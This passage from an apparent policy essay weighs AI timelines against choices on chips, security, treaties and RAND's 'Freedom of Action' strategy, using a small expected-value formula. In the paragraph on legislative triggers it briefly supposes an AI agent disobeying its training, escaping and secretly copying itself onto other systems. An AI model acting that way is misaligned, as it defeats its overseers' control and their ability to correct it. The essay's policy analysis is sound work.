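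| **Treaties** | Seek a narrow agreement that inspectors could check with today's tools | Negotiate verified limits on the largest projects | Cooperate on standards, and avoid terms tied to today's hardware | Verification technology and crisis hotlines |

A speaker has to use the same column for both competition and safety. Someone who says that AI will decide the contest with China by 2028 can argue for any amount of racing, but can't consistently put off securing model weights until the next decade. A campaigner who expects an uncontrollable AI by 2028 can't offer, as the main remedy, a treaty that would take ten years to negotiate.

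The choice of timeline matters most for chip policy. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that by 2035 China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls, so the controls might have helped it get ahead. By his account, White House officials considered this danger when they drafted the controls, but were thinking about shorter timelines. He adds that by 2035 China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. A sceptic about AGI can use these points to argue for chip sales, but they don't help someone who expects a decisive race by 2028 make that case.

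Security takes longer to improve than a short timeline allows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that AI companies could reach the top two of five security levels through quick fixes over a few months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that security measures respond to demonstrations of what AI can do, while support for innovation continues. Waiting for a demonstration works if the danger is still several years away when it happens. On a short timeline, somebody may steal the model weights before a government that waits has acted to protect them. The same review warns that many of the preparations it describes might not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right.

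Laws also take time, so people who believe in short timelines have a reason to want rules with triggers, which let a legislature act before it agrees on a forecast. Some sceptics are willing to name triggers. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who doubts that takeoff will be fast promised to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent, or created security threats far worse than recent ones. The promise also applied if an AI agent disobeyed its training, broke out and secretly copied itself onto other systems.

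This is a good way to disagree about AI, since both sides can check whether the conditions have been met. But growth and unemployment would make poor triggers for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, because one could begin inside a single laboratory long before it affected the economy.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts some of the earliest dates for transformative AI, has also made one of the most drastic treaty proposals. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan is consistent with the group's forecast, but it would require extraordinary cooperation within a few years.

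At the other end, RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* says that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it should prepare for a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. On that view, a few months' delay in releasing a model matters little.

Most people should give some probability to all three columns. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. He warns officials against picking whichever credible timeline they like just because experts disagree. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't erupt just because experts find that outcome credible too. He also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then only the crudest responses will probably be left.

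The last column of the table therefore deserves the most attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* counts evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research among the investments that are useful in many scenarios. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends finding such investments with Robust Decision Making. Analysts test each candidate policy in hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, so they don't have to agree on a forecast first. The paper also finds few proposals for coordination and crisis management compared with work on preventing accidents. Little is lost by preparing a hotline or an emergency plan that is never needed.

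### RAND's proposal to keep options open

In September 2026 RAND proposed a national strategy built around this uncertainty, which it calls "Freedom of Action". According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the aim is to preserve America's ability to secure a geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives with control over its own future. The strategy has four parts:

- Invest in AI safety, in tools that keep people in charge, and in sharing the benefits of AI.
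- Learn what the most advanced systems can do at home and abroad, and develop technology for checking possible agreements.
- Overhaul the national security agencies so that they can use AI and cope with it.
- Help citizens, companies and officials to respond, partly through emergency plans prepared in advance.

RAND compares seven simpler strategies, from American dominance to a verified worldwide halt. The most pessimistic is to build hardened, self-sustaining settlements for survivors in case everything else fails. RAND names five uncertainties that determine which strategy is best, and the formula includes all five.

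| RAND's uncertainty | Where it enters the formula |
|---|---|
| How soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits | *p*, for a dangerous level of AI |
| Whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably | *c* |
| Whether countries can cooperate on restraint | *w* and *c*, through the rival's response |
| Whether one country can gain a decisive advantage | *w* and *B* |
| Whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme | *w* |

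Only the first of the five uncertainties is mainly about timing. Much of the public argument about AI is about dates, but a government that knew the exact date would still face the other four.

The formula also shows why keeping options open can be valuable. Suppose the government in the first example doesn't know whether racing adds 1 point or 5 to the chance of catastrophe, and considers the two equally likely. Racing is worth +0.035 if the answer is 1 point and −0.025 if it is 5, so racing blindly is worth +0.005 on average. If the government could find out first, it would race in the safe case and hold back in the dangerous one, which is worth

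(0.035 + 0) / 2 = +0.0175.

Being able to find out before choosing adds 0.0125, two and a half times the value of racing blindly. The gain would shrink if finding out took so long that the country lost its lead.

Other RAND researchers have given similar advice. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six strategies and identifies several "no-regret" steps. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) says that before people can enjoy AI's benefits, they need a society in which they keep meaningful control alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI industry more resilient. Agreement within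 one institution is weaker evidence than agreement between several, but the advice doesn't depend on any particular predicted date for transformative AI.

The strategy's main difficulty is that some options conflict. Rebuilding the Pentagon around AI keeps American dominance possible, but it could also persuade Beijing that the United States is racing, which would make a treaty harder to reach. A government will eventually have to choose which options to give up. Keeping options open also costs money. Clark thinks the United States is in practice following the strategy RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and rapid improvement to produce safety along the way. He compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes in that race, so readers may wonder how much restraint he would accept.

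### The cost of preparing for a superintelligence that doesn't come

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. In a passage quoted by an Astral Codex Ten reader, they say that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market. Encouraging open-source AI would spread power and make society more resilient, but could release a superintelligence that nobody could control. They conclude that a compromise is unlikely to work for such measures, though greater transparency helps in both cases.

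In the formula, this objection is about *k*. Suppose racing adds 4 points to the chance of catastrophe, so that the bracket is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Suppose also that restraint would do some harm whether or not transformative AI arrived, which makes *k* +0.002. The net value of racing is then

0.002 − 0.02 × *p*,

and restraint is the better policy only if *p* is above 10 per cent. The objection is therefore strong for someone with a long timeline. It is much weaker for someone who gives transformative AI a 30 or 40 per cent chance of arriving in the period, unless the harm from restraint is several times larger.

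Advocates of a slowdown sometimes treat this harm as zero. Readers of Astral Codex Ten challenged a remark that the plan to slow AI down wouldn't matter much either way if AI was only going to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. They replied that a slowdown would delay those innovations. One argued that slowing AI down ten years ago would have prevented AlphaFold, an AI system that has greatly helped biomedical research. Another answered that AlphaFold is a narrow system, which limits on superintelligence needn't restrict. An agency with the power to raid illegal data centres might also abuse that power, a concern that is harder to address by drafting the rules carefully.

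AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the slow-AI forecast itself. It denies that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. If it is right, *p* and *c* are higher than Narayanan and Kapoor think. But restrictions would do the same harm if progress turned out to be slow, so their supporters still have to estimate that harm.

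Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), calls efforts to stop powerful AI from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience now may have to take harsher and less effective measures later. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) makes resilience and risk management part of the case for competing well. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases would be useful on any timeline, though they might not stop a superintelligence.

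### Questions for any speaker

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. A shared scenario makes it harder for anyone to change forecasts between subjects. Interviewers and committee members can get some of the same benefit by asking for a speaker's forecast before the speaker knows which policy it will affect.

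1. What would the AI you are talking about be able to do, and how likely is it to exist by the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035?
2. Do you use those same probabilities when you discuss China and when you discuss safety? If not, what explains the difference?
3. Bauschard asks what it means to lead in AI. Which abilities would the winner lead in, by how much, and for how long?
4. By how many percentage points would your policy change the chance of winning and the chance of catastrophe?
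5. What do you expect the rival to do in response, and what would change your mind about that?
6. If your policy includes a slowdown, who would decide when it starts, how would anyone check compliance, and when would it end? (Clark reports similar questions from a research agenda on the pace of AI.)
7. What would your policy cost if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2040?
8. What evidence would make you move your dates by five years, and which of your policies on chips, security, testing, regulation and treaties would you then change?
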